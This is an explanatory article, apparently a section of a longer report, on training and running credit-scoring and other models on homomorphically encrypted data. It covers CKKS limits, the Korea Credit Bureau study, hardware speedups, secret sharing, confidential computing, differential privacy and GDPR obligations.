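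Roth and colleagues recommend a pilot in "shadow mode" as the next step. The shared model would score real payments alongside each bank's existing system but would not block any, so its false alarms would not stop customers' payments. Investigators could later compare the two sets of alarms.

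## Credit scoring on encrypted data

The fraud detectors learned from several banks' payments while each bank kept its own records. With homomorphic encryption, a bank sends encrypted records to an outside server, which can train a credit-scoring model on them without being able to read the records or the finished model. Several banks could also pool their encrypted records to build a better credit score than any could alone.

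### Adding and multiplying without the key

In a toy version, the bank's secret key might be 100,003. To encrypt a number below 100, the bank adds a random multiple of 100, called the noise, and a random multiple of the key. To decrypt, it divides by the key and takes the last two digits of the remainder.

| Ciphertext (encrypted number) | Where it comes from | Remainder | Decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
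| 500,218 | Bank: 3 + 200 + 5 × 100,003 | 203 | 3 |
| 800,128 | Bank: 4 + 100 + 8 × 100,003 | 104 | 4 |
| 1,300,346 | Server adds the two | 307 | 7 |
| 400,238,427,904 | Server multiplies the two | 21,112 | 12 |

The server gets both answers right without knowing the key. But addition barely increases the remainder, while multiplication makes it about a hundred times larger. If the server multiplies the last ciphertext by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder should be 4,285,736, which is larger than the key. Dividing by the key then leaves 85,610, so the bank reads 10 instead of 36.

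Anyone could break this toy scheme quickly. Real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but multiplication causes the same problem. The most common choice for machine learning is CKKS, which works with approximate decimals and typically packs 32,768 of them into one ciphertext. A CKKS ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels, and each multiplication normally uses one. When the levels run out, further multiplication would make the data unrecoverable, as *ReBoot* (2025) explains. Starting with more levels requires larger ciphertexts, which use more memory and take longer to process.

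The server can restore some levels by bootstrapping, which in effect carries out much of the decryption while the data stays encrypted. This takes a long series of additions, multiplications and other steps. *Logistic Regression on Homomorphic Encrypted Data at Scale* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2019) reported roughly 50 milliseconds for an addition, 2 seconds for a multiplication and 10 minutes for a bootstrapping. Bootstrapping also uses up levels itself. In the *FIDESlib* tests (Agulló-Domingo, Vera-López and colleagues, 2025), a ciphertext with a maximum of 29 levels had 9 to 13 left after bootstrapping.

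### Replacing the logistic curve

Because the server can only add and multiply, it can only calculate polynomials. A logistic regression adds up a customer's weighted features to get a score $x$, then turns the score into a probability with the logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The curve needs an exponential and a division, so designers replace it with a polynomial that has a similar shape. Han and colleagues used

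$$0.5 + 0.15x - 0.0015x^3$$

which they fitted to the curve for scores between −8 and 8.

| Score | Logistic curve | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 100.4% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 93.2% |
| 12 | almost 100% | −29.2% |

The polynomial's errors are tolerable inside the range it was fitted to, but outside it they can grow large enough to ruin training. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, trained a model on census records with a polynomial fitted between −7 and 7. By step 1,080 some scores had reached −15, and six steps later they were near −4,000. A server working on encrypted data would have carried on, because it cannot see the scores. Fitting the polynomial over a wider range would prevent this, but the fit would be worse unless the designer added higher powers, which use more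 levels. Zhou and colleagues instead added a penalty that keeps the model's weights, and therefore its scores, within a range they can prove in advance.

Comparisons and square roots need polynomial substitutes too, and CKKS cannot directly look up an encrypted value in a table. Decision trees are therefore awkward, since every branch is a comparison. Each layer of a neural network involves multiplication, so deeper networks use more levels. Bootstrapping makes greater depth possible but adds computation. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes using it for a language model with eight billion parameters. For a bank that wants a credit score with a reasonable amount of computation, these limits favour logistic regression or a very shallow network.

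### The Korean credit records

Han and colleagues gave the first convincing demonstration of training a model on encrypted data using real financial records. Korea Credit Bureau supplied records on 1,266,325 people, each with 200 features on matters such as loans, credit cards and late payments. The model predicted whether a person's credit rating was below a threshold. The researchers trained it on 422,108 encrypted records and sent the encrypted model to the bureau, which decrypted it and tested it on the other 844,217.

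Training took 1,060 minutes, or nearly 18 hours, on one machine with eight processor cores. The same algorithm took the bureau several minutes on unencrypted data. The encrypted records took up about 4 GB and the public key another 2 GB, which an ordinary server can handle.

The encrypted model was right 80% of the time and had an AUROC of about 80%. The bureau compared it with the ordinary model on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common measure in credit scoring. The statistic is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the share of low-rated people a model flags and the share of everyone else it flags. The encrypted model scored 50.84 and the ordinary one 51.99, so encryption lowered the score by about one point. The bureau considered this result sufficient.

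That comparison isolates the effect of encryption but leaves out the effect of choosing a simple model. If the bureau could have done better with decision trees on readable data, the true loss of accuracy was larger. The size of the training set also overstates how much data was used. Each training step used a batch of 512 records, so 200 steps covered at most 102,400, about a quarter of the set. The researchers had to fix the number of steps beforehand, using a rough figure from the bureau, because the server could not measure whether the model was still improving. They suggested that a data owner could decrypt the model every 100 steps and decide whether to continue.

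### Faster training on graphics processors

A smaller test in the same study, on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, took 132 minutes. Its set-up has since become a standard speed benchmark for encrypted computing on graphics processors, according to the review *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025).

Much of the progress has come from that hardware. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 45,000 encrypted loan records with 25 features, in batches of 1,024. One training step, including bootstrapping, took 7.2 seconds on a 12-core processor and 0.169 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At the graphics card's speed, 200 steps would take about 34 seconds. The Korean records had eight times as many features, so the two training times are not directly comparable, but the improvement is clearly very large. Bootstrapping still took 86% of each step. Agulló-Domingo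 and colleagues were testing software speed and did not report how well the model predicted.

Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and J.P. Morgan, trained a model on encrypted records of credit-card customers and measured how well it predicted default. They also added noise for differential privacy, with an epsilon of 1. At a standard level of security, each training step took 343 seconds on 50 processor threads, for a batch of only 98 records. The model's accuracy was 78.0%, no better than approving everyone, because about 78% of customers in this dataset did not default. Its AUROC was a modest 68.9%. Encryption does not seem to be the reason for these weak results, because standard differentially private training on the unencrypted records did no better.

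Small neural networks can now be trained on encrypted data too. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026) reports training one on encrypted images of handwritten digits in 49 minutes. The training made ten passes over 4,800 images, far fewer records than a bank's full customer table would hold. Processing ran about 49 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor.

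### Scoring one encrypted applicant

A bank can avoid most of this overhead by training on readable records and encrypting data only for prediction. This suits a lender that wants an outside company to score applicants without seeing their details. *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Approval Using Homomorphic SVM* (Faneela, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2025) reports that prediction took 44.9 milliseconds per applicant with encryption and 2.9 milliseconds without it. Accuracy was 97.1% with encryption and 97.5% without it. That difference is not meaningful, because the test set was only a fifth of the 690 applicants and a single applicant changes accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

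Medical images require deeper networks, which need far more time and memory to run on encrypted data. The network in *FHEON* (2025), which is small by current standards, needed 403 seconds and 20.4 GB of memory to process one encrypted image. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) describes a less demanding method for tissue slides. Each hospital runs the deep part of the network on its own unencrypted images, reduces each image to 768 numbers, and encrypts only those. The server then classifies an image in 66 milliseconds, about 36 times slower than without encryption, using 411 MB of memory. Accuracy was 90.0%, modestly lower than without encryption.

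Another compromise is to send intermediate results back to the data owner, who decrypts them, calculates the functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data, and encrypts the results again. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) used this approach, and processing one example still took 1.86 hours. The data owner also sees what enters and leaves each section of the network and can work out the model's weights with ordinary regression, which a credit bureau that sells access to a secret scoring formula would not accept.

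### Secret sharing and protected chips

Secure multiparty computation divides the data between several computers so that none of them can read it alone. To protect an income of 40, a bank might send 65 to one server and −25 to another. A second income of 30 becomes 12 and 18. Each server adds the numbers it holds, giving 77 and −7, and the two results sum to 70. The secure aggregation used in hospital federations is a version of this limited to totals. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, so the network often limits the speed. Even so, Han and colleagues estimated from another team's results that this approach would train their handwriting model in minutes, 10 to 100 times faster than their own method. But the participants have to stay online throughout, communication grows quickly as more join, and the servers must not collude. With homomorphic encryption, the bank can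 send its data and disconnect until the result is ready. *When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combines the two techniques for logistic regression in risk control.

In confidential computing, the bank sends encrypted records to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that decrypts them and keeps out the cloud company's staff and other software. Before sending anything, the bank can request a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it is running. The processor works on readable numbers, so it needs no polynomials or bootstrapping, and the bank can train decision trees or a deep network with the usual accuracy. The slowdown is normally far smaller than with homomorphic encryption. However, the bank has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips,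 for example by measuring tiny differences in timing or tampering with the memory, whereas homomorphic encryption leaves no readable copy on the server to extract.

### After decryption

Homomorphic encryption mainly increases computing time and limits the choice of model, whereas differential privacy lowers accuracy however powerful the computer is. The approximations used in homomorphic encryption also introduce small errors, but these lowered the score by about one point in the Korean test, and a bank can reduce them with more computing power.

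Encryption also does not stop the decrypted model from leaking information about customers. The bank could give the key only to trusted users, but then it could not publish the model.

Zhou and colleagues combined encryption with differential privacy. In their system, the bank encrypts random noise along with its records, and the server adds the noise during training. Ordinary DP-SGD is hard to run on encrypted data because it clips each record's influence, which requires comparisons, a square root and a division. A training step with clipping needed 24 levels and took about five times as long as a step with their method, which needs 9. Approximating clipping with polynomials can also break the privacy guarantee undetected, because if a value falls outside the polynomial's range, one customer may influence the model far more than the noise can hide. Their proof covers models such as logistic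 regression but does not yet extend to neural networks in general.

### Encrypted records in law

A bank that encrypts its customers' records and keeps the key still holds personal data, because it can decrypt the records. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymity, a cloud company that trains the model for the bank, following its instructions, also holds personal data, even though it cannot read them. The company therefore has legal duties of its own, such as keeping the records secure.

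An independent recipient without the key has a better argument that the data are anonymous in its hands. But the EDPB counts decryption by someone else as a possible means of identification, so control of the key matters when several banks pool their records. A bank that holds the whole key and can access the pool can read its competitors' customer files. Han and colleagues point to schemes that split the key so that the banks can decrypt the model only by acting together. This makes misuse harder, but the banks can still combine their shares of the key, and each can still identify its own customers.

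Article 32 of the GDPR names encryption as an example of an appropriate security measure, and under Article 34 a bank does not have to tell customers about a breach if encryption has made the stolen data unreadable. Kollnig and Inverarity agree that cryptographic methods support confidentiality, but warn that these methods can make other duties harder to meet. If nobody can see what a server is calculating, it is difficult to check that the banks are using the data only for the agreed purpose. Easier sharing may also encourage banks to collect and share more data than they need, contrary to the principle of data minimisation.

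The bank must still meet its other duties under the GDPR, and even a simple erasure request could be awkward to fulfil. Researchers in the Korean project encrypted people's records in blocks of 512, so a bank using that design would probably have to re-encrypt a whole block to remove one customer.
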